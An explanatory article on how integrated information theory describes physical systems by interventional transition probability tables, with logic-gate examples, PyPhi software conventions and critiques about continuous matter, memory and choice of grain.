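# How integrated information theory models a physical system as units with transition probabilities, from logic gates to digital hardware

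## What integrated information theory needs to know about a physical system

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. They list a handful of properties that they think every experience has (an experience is one whole, for example, and it has a border), then work out what a physical system would need to be like to have matching properties. They conclude that the system must have causal power over itself and that this power must be irreducible, meaning that the parts acting together must constrain the system's own past and future states in a way that the parts acting separately do not. According to IIT, a system is conscious if it has more of this power than any system that overlaps with it. Whether a system is conscious therefore depends on its hardware (which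 physical parts act on which others, and how), not on the program it runs or how cleverly it behaves.

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, conclude that present-day computers could come to do everything people do without experiencing anything. On this theory, the obstacle is how their circuits are connected, not the silicon they are made of. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory implies that a machine that reproduced the brain's connections in its physical circuitry would be as conscious as the brain, while a machine that produced the same behaviour through circuits without feedback would have little integrated information or none. IIT therefore differs from computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. *From cacophony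 to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, explicitly distinguishes the two.

Integrated information theory describes a physical system only by a table of what the system does next after someone puts it into each of its possible states.

### Units, states and time steps

In IIT, a substrate is a set of interacting units, and a unit is a part that has at least two states and that an experimenter can both set and observe. The definition doesn't specify what a unit is made of or how large it is. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) mentions neurons, the molecules inside a single neuron and whole areas of the cortex as possible units.

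The modeller has to choose the units, the states each unit can be in, and the length of the time step, which together make up the grain of the model. For neurons, a step might last 100 milliseconds, and a neuron might count as ON if it fires a burst of impulses during the step and OFF otherwise. Most IIT models use two states per unit, written here as 1 and 0. IIT papers often write +1 and −1 instead, or use a capital letter for a unit that is ON and a small letter for one that is OFF. A substrate of *n* such units has 2ⁿ joint states, so three units have 8 and ten have 1,024.

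Time in the model advances in discrete steps. At each step every unit is in some state, and the states of all the units together determine either each unit's next state or the probabilities of its possible next states. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) assume both discrete steps and a finite number of states in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the reference paper for the current version of the theory.

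### Logic gates

The easiest units to work with are logic gates, the elementary switching circuits of digital electronics. A typical IIT example, according to Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, has three to six two-state units, often AND, OR or XOR gates. The small size is partly a necessity, because the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of units. Five gates are enough for most purposes. COPY and NOT have one input each:

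| Input now | COPY next | NOT next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND, OR and XOR have two:

| Inputs now | AND next | OR next | XOR next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate only if at least one is, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate only if exactly one is. A gate that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 or both are 0 is called XNOR, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes AND this way.

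The headings are "now" and "next" because a gate in an IIT model takes one time step to respond to its inputs. The gate itself is a unit, and its output is its state. In a textbook circuit diagram, the delay hardly matters, but here it allows gates to feed each other in a loop. For example, unit A could be a COPY gate that reads B, while B is a NOT gate that reads A. If both start at 0, then at the next step A has copied B's 0 and B has inverted A's 0, so the pair is at 0, 1 (A's state first). It then goes to 1, 1, then to 1, 0, and then back to 0, 0. These four transitions make up the complete table for this pair.

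### Probabilities that depend on a state

Physical parts are not perfectly reliable, so the table has to hold probabilities. Each entry is a conditional probability, written p(next | now), which is the probability of a next state given the present one. For example, if a COPY gate errs one time in ten and its input is 1, its next state is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. If a gate never errs, every entry in its table is 0 or 1.

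The same goes for several units at once. In an example from Grasso and colleagues, a pair of units that are both OFF has a probability of 0.81 of staying that way and 0.09 of moving to the state where only A is ON, which leaves 0.10 for the other two states. These four probabilities form one row of the table and must add up to 1, because the pair is always in one of the four states. The complete table has a row for every starting state and is called the transition probability matrix, or TPM.

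### Observing a state and imposing it

To fill in such a row, IIT requires putting the system into the starting state from outside and observing what it does. Waiting until the system happens to be in that state and then observing it can give a different result.

Suppose a hall lamp and a landing lamp run off the same switch, which is up half the time. Whenever the landing lamp is lit, the hall lamp is lit too, so the observed probability of a lit hall lamp, given a lit landing lamp, is 1. But if someone lights the landing lamp from a battery, regardless of the switch, the hall lamp is lit only half the time, just as it would be if the landing lamp were kept dark. If someone puts the switch up by hand, the hall lamp comes on every time. The switch therefore has causal power over the hall lamp and the landing lamp has none, even though an observer would see that each is perfectly correlated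 with the hall lamp.

Imposing a state on a system is an intervention, written do(u) in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. In the example, p(hall lit | landing lit) is 1, while p(hall lit | do(landing lit)) is 0.5. The entries of IIT's table are all interventional probabilities, like the second of these. Albantakis and colleagues describe the table as giving the probability of each next state once someone has initialised the system into each possible state.

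Misleading correlations are one reason for the rule. Another is that a system left to itself may never enter some of its states. If a gate's two inputs come from the same source, for example, they are always both 0 or both 1. An AND gate and an OR gate would then both output the same value as the source, so observation alone couldn't distinguish them. An XOR gate would always output 0 and could be mistaken for a broken wire. But if one input is forced to 1 and the other to 0, AND gives 0 while OR and XOR give 1. IIT treats what a gate would do in a state that never occurs as part of what the gate is, and only an intervention can reveal it.

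An experimenter can easily put a handful of gates into every possible combination of states to measure their transition probabilities. Doing this with the billions of cells in a brain is hopeless, as Grasso and colleagues acknowledge. For larger systems, modellers instead write a rule for each unit that gives its probability of turning ON for each combination of inputs, then calculate the table of transition probabilities from those rules. The rules must still describe what would happen under intervention, because a table based only on what usually happens is wrong for IIT's purposes.

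### From the table to a verdict

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a substrate of three units, A, B and C, in which A is OFF and the other two are ON. They begin with a table of 64 probabilities, one for each transition from one of the eight starting states to one of the eight next states.

The second step is to choose a candidate system, the subset of units to test. If the candidate is A and B, unit C is a background unit, and the third step removes its contribution. This is necessary because IIT measures the power that a system has over itself. The method is causal marginalization, which averages over the states of C so that it cannot contribute causes or effects. For effects, the analyst knows C's present state and holds C there. For causes, C's earlier state is unknown, so the analyst weights each possible state by its probability given the current state of the whole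 substrate. The original table thus yields two smaller ones for A and B, one for effects and one for causes.

The fourth step is to measure the candidate system's intrinsic information, in units called ibits. This is how strongly the system's current state picks out one particular state of that system as its cause, or one as its effect. The score is high if the current state raises the probability of that cause or effect far above chance and leaves little probability for the alternatives. The theory uses the cause state and the effect state with the highest scores. Tononi and Boly draw a three-unit network in which the current state of A and B (A OFF, B ON) picks out the reverse state (A ON, B OFF) as both its cause and its effect.

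The fifth step tests whether the candidate is a single system, since it can score high at this point without being one. For example, two COPY gates that each read only themselves determine their joint next state with certainty, but neither affects the other. The analyst divides the candidate into parts, cuts the influence between them in one direction or both, and recalculates. System integrated information, written φs ("system phi"), is how much of the system's power over itself is lost when it is cut at its weakest point. If cause and effect give different values, the smaller one is used.

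For the two gates that copy only themselves, φs is zero because a cut between them removes no influence. It is also zero if A influences B but B does not influence A, because cutting the direction from B to A changes nothing. The theory therefore counts circuits without feedback as not integrated, however complex they are. If each gate copies the other, φs is above zero, because cutting either direction makes one gate's next state random. A single unit can also have a φs above zero if it acts on itself, and Grasso and colleagues treat such a unit as the smallest system that could have an experience.

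The last step is to compare each candidate that has a positive φs with every other set that shares a unit with it. In the example, A and B together have a φs of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A by itself has 0.04. The pair has a higher φs than every set that overlaps with it, so it is a complex, which IIT counts as conscious. Unit C is not part of it, even though C interacts with the other two. The analyst then looks for further complexes among the remaining units, since no unit can belong to two complexes at once. Strictly, the analyst should also compare different grains, because another choice of units, states or time step might give a higher value.

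φs determines which units form a conscious system. A second quantity, Φ ("big phi", or structure integrated information), is meant to say how much consciousness the system has. To get it, the analyst goes back inside the complex and examines every subset of its units, asking which cause and which effect each subset has within the complex and how these overlap. Each of these components has its own integrated information, and Φ is the sum. The number of possible components explodes. By the upper bounds that Tononi and Boly give, a complex of three two-state units can have up to 7 subsets with causes and effects of their own and 127 relations of overlap among them. With four units the limits are 15 and 32,767.

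Finding φs for a large system is no easier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that the 302 neurons in a nematode worm's nervous system can be divided into parts in about 10⁴⁶⁷ ways.

Both quantities depend on the hardware's current state. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that the quantities vary from moment to moment as the state changes, and that the borders of the complex may vary too.

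### Three views of the table

IIT calculates everything else from this table, so much of the disagreement about how it treats hardware is about whether the table is the right starting point. According to IIT, a complete table ideally leaves nothing out, because to exist physically is to have causes and effects, and the table lists them all. Critics who start from physics, such as Barrett and colleagues, reply that the best physical theories describe continuous fields, not discrete units, and that the table's probabilities have no unique values when a system's future depends on more than its present state. Functionalists hold that only the pattern of state changes matters. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) argues that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal and computational organisation, then anything that really has that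 organisation is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation.

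## The case for describing a system entirely by its transition probabilities

IIT's proponents justify describing a system by a table of transition probabilities with a claim about existence. They hold that a thing exists, in physical terms, if it can "take and make a difference", meaning that other things can change it and it can change other things. Albantakis and colleagues call this the principle of being. They cite a precedent in Plato's *Sophist*, where a speaker says that anything able to affect something else or be affected really exists. IIT requires both abilities. PyPhi's *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, a page of worked examples for the software that IIT researchers use, includes a unit that responds to two others while nothing responds to it. The unit scores 1 for information about its causes and 0 for information about its effects. IIT uses the smaller number, so the unit by itself doesn't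 meet the requirement for existence within that system.

Integrated information theory uses the word "physical" just as sparingly. According to the theory, experience is the one thing nobody can doubt, and brains, gates and everything else outside experience are hypotheses that explain why experience is so regular. The evidence for any of these things is that a conscious observer can manipulate it and see reliable results. Someone who has tried every manipulation and recorded how often each result follows therefore has all the evidence there could be.

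On this view, a complete table for a circuit already covers every property that affects how its parts respond to each other. If their electric charge has such an effect, for example, some row of the table would have different numbers without it. A property with no such effect could never be measured, so there is no reason to believe in it. Laws of nature likewise add nothing to the table. "This is an OR gate" is a short way of writing four pairs of inputs and outputs, and someone who already has the four pairs learns nothing more from the rule. Albantakis and colleagues expect that a full account of the smallest units would leave "neither room nor need" for intrinsic properties or laws.

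The argument is weakest in its step from "nobody could detect it" to "it does not exist". A philosopher who thinks that powers must belong to something with a nature of its own can accept every number in the table and still ask what has these powers. Albantakis and colleagues don't claim to refute this view. They present their assumptions as methodological guidelines and defend them as they would any explanation, by how much it covers and how simple it is. But they can't easily give the assumption up, because IIT identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects derived from the table, "with no additional ingredients". If some feature of a system affected its experience but not the table, the identity would be false.

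### The formal definition

Let *U* be a substrate of *n* units, *u* its current state and *u′* a possible next state. The transition probability matrix is the function

T(u, u′) = p(u′ | do(u)),

with one value for every pair of states. Besides a finite number of states and discrete time steps, Albantakis and colleagues require conditional independence, which means that the probability of a joint next state is the product of the probabilities for the individual units:

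p(u′ | do(u)) = p(u′₁ | do(u)) × p(u′₂ | do(u)) × … × p(u′ₙ | do(u)).

The reason for this rule, as Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *PyPhi*, explain, is that IIT allows no instantaneous causation. Units influence each other only from one step to the next, so once the whole current state is fixed, nothing remains that could tie one unit's next state to another's. (Parts that do affect each other within a step break the rule.)

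This mathematics is not specific to consciousness. *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) with Simple Maths* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Yan and colleagues, 2024) restates the table as a Markov kernel, the standard name in probability theory for a rule that assigns each state a probability distribution over outcomes. A kernel does not specify how often each starting state occurs. When IIT averages over starting states, it weights them equally.

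The definition also provides a test for the principle of being. A substrate passes only if its table of transition probabilities differs from chance. If every row held the same numbers, imposing one state rather than another would not affect which state follows, and the units would have no power over each other.

### Three gates that read each other

A network of three logic gates, which IIT papers have used since 2014, shows what such a table looks like. Gate A is an OR gate that reads B and C, gate B is an AND gate that reads A and C, and gate C is an XOR gate that reads A and B. All three update at the same time. With states written in the order ABC, 101 means that A and C are ON and B is OFF. From there, A turns ON because C is ON, B turns ON because A and C both are, and C turns ON because exactly one of A and B is. The next state is therefore 111. Working through the other seven states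 in the same way gives the full table:

| Now | 000 next | 100 next | 010 next | 110 next | 001 next | 101 next | 011 next | 111 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
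| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the state-by-state form, with a row and a column for every state. Because of the product rule, a shorter table has the same content. It has one column per unit, and each entry is the probability that the unit will be ON at the next step:

| Now | A ON next | B ON next | C ON next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
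| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the state-by-unit form (Mayner and colleagues write "state-by-node"). Multiplying along a row recovers the long form. If each gate errs one time in ten, the row for 101 is 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, and the probability of moving to 111 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The probability of moving to 110, with only C in error, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

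We can work out the network's wiring from the table. With A and C both OFF, switching B from OFF to ON changes A's next state from 0 to 1, as the rows for 000 and 010 show, so B acts on A. Switching A never changes the entry in A's column, whatever the states of B and C, so A does not take input from itself. We cannot work out the table from the wiring, because a diagram of arrows shows only that each gate takes input from the other two. Ten of the sixteen possible two-input gates depend on both inputs, so a thousand different error-free networks fit that one diagram. This is a good reason to treat the table, rather than the circuit diagram, as the fundamental description.

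In integrated information theory, what the gates are made of does not affect Φ. In *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, Danilczuk, Pokropski and Suffczynski (2026) rebuilt the network from three simulated neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and fires if its voltage is within a set range. Each incoming impulse adds 50 millivolts. A neuron that fires at 50 millivolts or above acts as an OR gate, one that fires at 100 or above as an AND gate, and one that fires from 50 up to but not including 100 as an XOR gate. When the voltage lasted for only one time step, the neurons had the same transition table as the gates. By the formulas of IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, they also had the same Φ in all six states that the network can enter from another state or from itself, for example 1.92 in state 100. Since Φ depends only on the table and the current state,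 this agreement checks the researchers' software but is not evidence for the theory. It does illustrate the theory's claim that the voltages and thresholds matter only through the transitions they produce.

### How fast the tables grow

For *n* two-state units, the long form has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ entries and the short form has 2ⁿ × n.

| Units | States | Entries, state by state | Entries, state by unit |
|---|---|---|---|
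| 3 | 8 | 64 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | 20,971,520 |

Each extra unit quadruples the long table and slightly more than doubles the short one. The rules for the individual units are far more compact than either table. A gate with two inputs needs four numbers, one for each combination of inputs, so twenty such gates need 80 numbers, while their short table has almost 21 million. The 80 numbers and the wiring together determine the table, so modellers can specify systems that are too large to measure row by row.

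### Complete tables and smallest units

The claim that nothing is left out applies only to an ideal table. The table must give an interventional probability for every transition from every state, and its units must be the smallest that anyone can observe and manipulate. Albantakis and colleagues call this assumption about units operational reductionism, or "atomism".

Missing rows matter even if the system never enters those states. In the three-gate network, no state leads to 010 or 011. If a modeller left out those two rows, six entries of the short table would be blank, and there would be 64 ways to fill them with zeros and ones. Even a modeller who knew the inputs to each gate could not tell whether C was an XOR gate or a gate that turns ON only when A is ON and B is OFF. These two gates behave differently only when A is OFF and B is ON, as in the missing rows.

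*Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, 2020) examines a published model of p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. The model gives p53 three levels of activity and two related quantities two levels each, for a total of 12 states. A standard method of converting it to two-state units replaces p53 with two switches, one for each threshold between levels. This produces 16 states, but in four of them the switch for the higher threshold is ON while the switch for the lower one is OFF. No level of p53 corresponds to that combination, so the original model provides no transition probabilities for those four states. Their four rows in the transition table have four blank entries each, which can be filled in 65,536 ways, and different ways can add different causal connections. Gomez and colleagues conclude that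 only a complete table is a proper causal model.

A table can also have all its rows and still be incomplete, because its states omit something that affects what happens next. This happened when Danilczuk and colleagues let their neurons' voltage persist for more than one step. They still recorded each neuron only as firing or not firing, but a silent neuron close to its threshold and a silent neuron at rest respond differently to the same input. The table therefore contained probabilities between 0 and 1, even though the simulation was deterministic. These probabilities depended on how often each hidden voltage occurred, because the researchers started the network once in each of its eight states and then counted transitions over 200 steps. Most of the transitions they counted therefore began in states that the network had entered by itself. They acknowledge that this procedure may violate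 the requirement that the present state determine the probabilities of the next one, and that they don't yet know when the procedure is valid.

Atomism is meant to prevent this kind of loss. If "OFF" for a large unit covers many arrangements of its smaller parts, and some of those arrangements have different effects, a table for the large unit averages over those differences. A table for the smallest units avoids this because they have no smaller parts. IIT allows the units of a conscious system to be larger than the smallest ones, but the modeller should derive the larger units from them. Whether matter has smallest units with a finite number of states is a question for physics, and critics doubt that it does.

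Albantakis and colleagues say that a practical model will be "neither complete nor atomic", and that it should capture the features relevant to what the modeller wants to explain. They describe their own networks as extremely simple simulations that illustrate the method. A complete and atomic model is far out of reach even for three neurons. Danilczuk and colleagues calculate that sorting each neuron's voltage into 100 bands would produce 100³, or a million, joint states. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic description of how ion channels produce a nerve impulse, needs five variables per neuron once it includes a connection to other neurons. Even with only two values per variable, three neurons would have 2¹⁵ states and a long table of about a billion entries.

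The philosophical argument therefore applies only to a complete table of transition probabilities, which nobody has for any physical object. Existing tables omit details, so a conclusion about a brain or a chip holds only if those details would not have changed it.

### Where the numbers come from

Measuring a transition table by intervention quickly becomes impractical as units are added. Deterministic gates need only one trial per row, but for unreliable units, measuring a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 900 trials per row, or 7,200 for the eight rows of a three-unit system. Twenty units would need over 940 million trials, or three years of continuous testing at 100 milliseconds per trial, and thirty units would need about 3,000 years.

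Modellers therefore usually calculate the table from rules for the units. For their three-unit example, Albantakis and colleagues use a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts the weighted sum of a unit's inputs into its probability of turning ON. The table is exact for the model, but testing how well it fits a real system takes experiments.

Some researchers instead estimate the table from recordings, without manipulating the system. *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* (2023) uses brain scans of people at rest, picks five regions from each brain network, and labels each region 1 or 0 according to whether its activity is above or below its own average. Each recording has 245 time points and the five regions have 32 joint states, which leaves an average of about eight observed transitions per row. Mayner and colleagues warn against assuming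 that tables from such recordings satisfy the theory's conditions. Without intervention, misleading correlations and states missing from the recording are also problems.

### What the PyPhi software takes as input

PyPhi is a free Python package that carries out IIT's calculations, and its main input is the table of transition probabilities. In PyPhi's *Getting started*, the user enters the table for a three-unit network as eight rows of three numbers, along with unit labels and the current state, 100. The user then chooses which units to include in the candidate system. With all three included, PyPhi returns a φs of 2.0 and a Φ of about 21.0. Changing the current state would require a new calculation, but the table would stay the same. *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (2026) relies on this by computing Φ once for each possible state, then assigning each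 moment of a recording the value for its state.

The user can also supply a connectivity matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that marks which units act on which. The matrix adds no information, because the table already determines the wiring, but it lets PyPhi skip influences that cannot exist. Without it, PyPhi treats every unit as possibly affecting every other, which still gives correct results but takes longer. An incorrect matrix can make the results wrong.

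PyPhi accepts both forms of the table and converts the long form to the short one. PyPhi's *Transition probability matrix conventions* warns that the conversion can lose information, because a long table may contain dependencies between units that the short table's separate columns cannot represent. The software therefore reports an error if a long table violates the product rule, which a short table always satisfies.

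The order of the rows is easier to get wrong. In PyPhi, the first unit must change fastest, so the rows run 000, 100, 010, 110 and so on, as in the tables above. With this order, adding another unit only adds rows at the end. If a user entered the short table for the three gates in the more familiar order 000, 001, 010, 011, the software would accept it and analyse a different network, in which A is an OR gate with inputs from itself and B.

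As of July 2026, the packaged release of PyPhi still implemented IIT 3.0, and users who wanted IIT 4.0 had to install the development version. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit for the older version at about 10 to 12 units. On a machine with 32 processor cores, a ring of three noisy gates took about a second to analyze, while a ring of seven took 2.75 hours. The time goes into evaluating the subsets of units and the ways of cutting them. The transition probability table is easy to store, since its short form has only 49,152 entries for twelve units.

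## The case that real matter does not come as discrete units

The units of a logic-gate network are known in advance because an engineer designed them as separate parts with two states each. Brain tissue and the silicon inside a gate have no such predefined units. Voltages vary smoothly, parts have parts of their own, and there is no natural boundary between one time step and the next. Some critics conclude that IIT's quantities have no definite value for real matter.

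Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued against IIT 3.0 on the grounds that real matter does not come as discrete units. They asked whether Φ has a value at all. This is separate from the familiar complaint that Φ takes too long to calculate, since a quantity can have a value that nobody can calculate. IIT requires Φ to have a value because the theory treats consciousness as a property that a physical system has regardless of who is observing it, like mass or charge.

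### Where the formulas give no answer

One of their objections concerned how IIT 3.0 compared probability distributions. It used the "earth mover's distance", which depends on how much probability has to move between states and how far, so it requires a distance between states. For two-state units, IIT 3.0 counted how many units differed. For units with more values, there are several reasonable rules, and nothing in the theory favoured one of them. If two states differ by 3 in one unit and by 4 in another, they are 7 apart if we add the differences, 5 apart in a straight line, and 4 apart if only the largest difference counts. IIT 4.0 largely removes this objection because it compares probabilities of a single selected state, which doesn't require distances between states.

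The other two objections still apply. IIT gives every possible state of a system equal weight (a later section explains why), but probability can't be spread evenly over a quantity that has no limits. Barrett and Mediano give the example of the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which has no exact maximum or minimum.

The remaining objection is that a table has no unique entry for a state whose future also depends on earlier states, as with the simulated neurons whose voltage persisted from step to step. Barrett and Mediano imagine a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, and a unit that is ON whenever the number is above a threshold. If the number is one above the threshold, the unit has an even chance of turning OFF at the next step. If the number is higher, the unit is certain to stay ON for another step. The table needs one probability for both cases, so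 it has to average over the infinitely many positions above the threshold. Averaging over the nearest ten gives a 0.95 probability of staying ON, and averaging over the nearest thousand gives 0.9995. The limit is 1, which would describe a unit that never turns OFF, even though the number always drops below the threshold eventually.

Barrett and colleagues renewed the argument against IIT 4.0 in 2026. Since the theory requires comparing every possible grain (every division into units, states and time steps), they argue that even one grain with memory leaves the answer undefined. Brain activity has memory at the grains modellers normally use. The present state can be redefined to include past states from further and further back, but for some systems, including the wandering number, the results never converge.

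### A decaying voltage cut into steps

For example, suppose a capacitor can hold up to 1 volt, loses half its voltage every 10 milliseconds, and counts as ON above 0.5 volts. Real circuits have better ways of turning voltages into states, which a later section covers. To set the capacitor to ON, an experimenter has to pick a voltage between 0.5 and 1 volt, and equal weighting makes every voltage in that range equally likely.

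After 10 milliseconds, even a full capacitor has fallen to 0.5 volts, so ON always leads to OFF. After 5 milliseconds, the capacitor has about 71% of its starting voltage, so it is still ON if it started above 0.71 volts. That is true for 59% of the starting voltages.

| Now | Probability of ON after 5 ms | Probability of ON after 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| OFF | 0 | 0 |
| ON | 0.59 | 0 |

The capacitor's present state makes no difference to its next state in the 10-millisecond table, so by that table it has no causal power over itself, but by the 5-millisecond table it has some. Whether the capacitor meets IIT's most basic requirement therefore depends on how often its state is measured.

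Tables for two step lengths can differ without contradiction. For a unit without memory, applying the 5-millisecond table twice would produce the 10-millisecond table. Here, it gives an ON capacitor a probability of 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.34, of staying ON at both of the next two readings, when the true probability is 0. A capacitor that has been ON at two readings in a row has at most 0.71 volts left, so it is certain to be OFF at the third. The 5-millisecond table doesn't capture this because "ON" covers both a freshly charged capacitor and one that is about to turn OFF. The 0.59 also depends on how the possible voltages are weighted. If the experimenter always charged the capacitor fully, the entry would be 1.

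Recording the exact voltage would remove the memory, because the present voltage completely determines the later ones, but the table would then need infinitely many rows. A model of this capacitor with a finite number of states therefore cannot completely describe the present.

### Proxies and approximations

According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has carried out IIT's full calculation on a realistic model of any physical system. Published calculations use small networks whose units are assumed to have no internal parts, whereas a neuron has parts all the way down to particles. The brain-scan study mentioned earlier also used a simplified model, which reduced each region to ones and zeros.

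The best-known experimental support for IIT comes from a different kind of measure, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. In awake people the response spreads widely and varies from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is more local and uniform. PCI measures that variety, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. In their 2022 preprint on IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues describe the measure used in such studies as "a crude approximation of Φ".

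Barrett and colleagues object to calling PCI an "approximation" of Φ. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path because both theories predict a path and physicists can calculate how far apart the predictions can be. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because it carries some information about living standards but no formula connects the two. Barrett and colleagues consider PCI a proxy too, since Φ has no defined value for a brain that PCI could be close to. Work on small logic-gate systems has found some relation between PCI and an earlier version of Φ, but several other proxies for Φ moved in opposite directions when researchers changed the same setting in simple models.

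This definition of "approximation" could be called stricter than ordinary usage. The criticism still matters, because PCI's success does little to support IIT's specific formulas. Barrett and colleagues count that success as real evidence that consciousness goes with brain activity that is both varied and integrated, but they note that rival theories can arguably explain the same results.

### Continuous fields

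The most successful theories in physics describe fields, which are quantities, such as electric field strength, that have a value at every point in space and change continuously. General relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all take this form. Space and time might turn out to be discrete at the Planck scale, around 10⁻³⁵ metres, but Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT's discrete units are not based on any such result. They think IIT would need to be reformulated to fit current physics.

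They suggest calculating consciousness from the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field at a single instant. Neurons would still matter as the structure that allows such a complicated field to form. The calculation would not refer to past or future states, so it would need no time step or equal weighting of states, and the problem with memory would disappear. The proposal would also drop the transition table, and with it IIT's claim that to exist is to have causes and effects. Barrett and Mediano accept that this would change the foundations of the theory. They also warn that the formula would still have to determine where one conscious system ends and the next begins, and that this might require the natural measure of distance they found missing in IIT 3.0. No such formula exists yet, and Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can find one.

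The success of field theories doesn't by itself show that a discrete table is wrong. An experimenter with real instruments can set and distinguish only a finite number of voltages, and IIT defines its smallest units as the finest that anyone can observe and manipulate. A defender could therefore argue that a continuous field is a convenient summary of a very large finite table. But this argument depends on what "can" means in IIT's definition. If it refers to present-day instruments, the smallest units will change when someone builds a better voltmeter, and a system's consciousness should not depend on that. If it means possible in principle, the argument assumes that nature has a smallest scale, which is what the critics question.

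### A useful model or a statement of what exists

How serious these objections are depends on what the table is for. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "weak" IIT, which looks for measurable features of brain activity that go with consciousness and help to explain it in particular settings, from "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience with the structure that IIT's formulas produce. In weak IIT, the table is a model like any other, so a researcher may choose 100-millisecond steps because they work well for neurons, just as an engineer may treat a steel beam as continuous although it consists of atoms.

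Strong IIT can't allow that freedom, since a different choice could change whether something is conscious. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) states that the transition table of the smallest units is the physical universe, not just a description of it.

Some of IIT's results need only the weak version of the theory. For example, IIT uses networks of units connected in a grid to offer an explanation of why visual space feels extended. Barrett and colleagues observe that this explanation doesn't require a value of Φ, only knowledge of which groups of units can't be split without cutting a connection. Albantakis defends small models on similar grounds, arguing that findings from a grid or modular network of a few units can carry over to much larger networks and lead to predictions that researchers can test on people. But IIT also concludes that a processor with the same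 behaviour as a human brain would feel nothing. Correlations found in human brains can't establish this, so the conclusion needs strong IIT and a single correct table of transition probabilities.

### Comparing every possible division

IIT's authors do not leave the choice of division to the analyst. They hold that the division with the highest φs is the one that really exists. On this view, the fact that 5 and 10 milliseconds give the capacitor different tables is no embarrassment. The analyst should calculate the result for both, and for every other interval, and keep the best. (How to build the tables for larger units is the subject of a later section.)

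Marshall and colleagues also address the problem of memory by assuming a bottom level of smallest units with no memory and deriving every coarser table of transition probabilities from it. To put a large unit into a state, they put its smallest parts into every sequence of states that counts as that state, with equal probability. This always gives a definite number, even if the large unit has memory when left to itself. In this version of the theory, one division with memory therefore does not make everything undefined, provided that the bottom level exists and has a finite number of states.

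Without such a level, there may be no candidate with the highest φs. A finite list of numbers always has a largest member, but an infinite list may not. The series 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, and the series ½, ⅔, ¾, … approaches 1 without reaching it. If φs followed either pattern as the divisions became finer, no candidate would qualify as a complex, because a complex must have a higher φs than every candidate that overlaps it. The theory would then imply that the system contains no consciousness at that place, even though every candidate had a positive φs.

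Intrinsic information, which IIT calculates before φs, shows how this could happen. For effects, it is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of the selected next state and q is that state's average probability over all starting states. A unit's voltage range can be divided into equal bands, each counted as a state. If the unit holds its voltage exactly, p is 1 and q is one divided by the number of bands. Noise might instead move the voltage to a random point within the quarter of the range where it started.

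| Bands | Exact unit (ibits) | Noisy unit (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.5 |

Four bands are best for the noisy unit, because finer bands separate voltages that the noise mixes up. The exact unit has no best division, since doubling the number of bands always adds another ibit. Noise can therefore give a continuous system a natural scale, but some systems may not have enough noise of the right kind.

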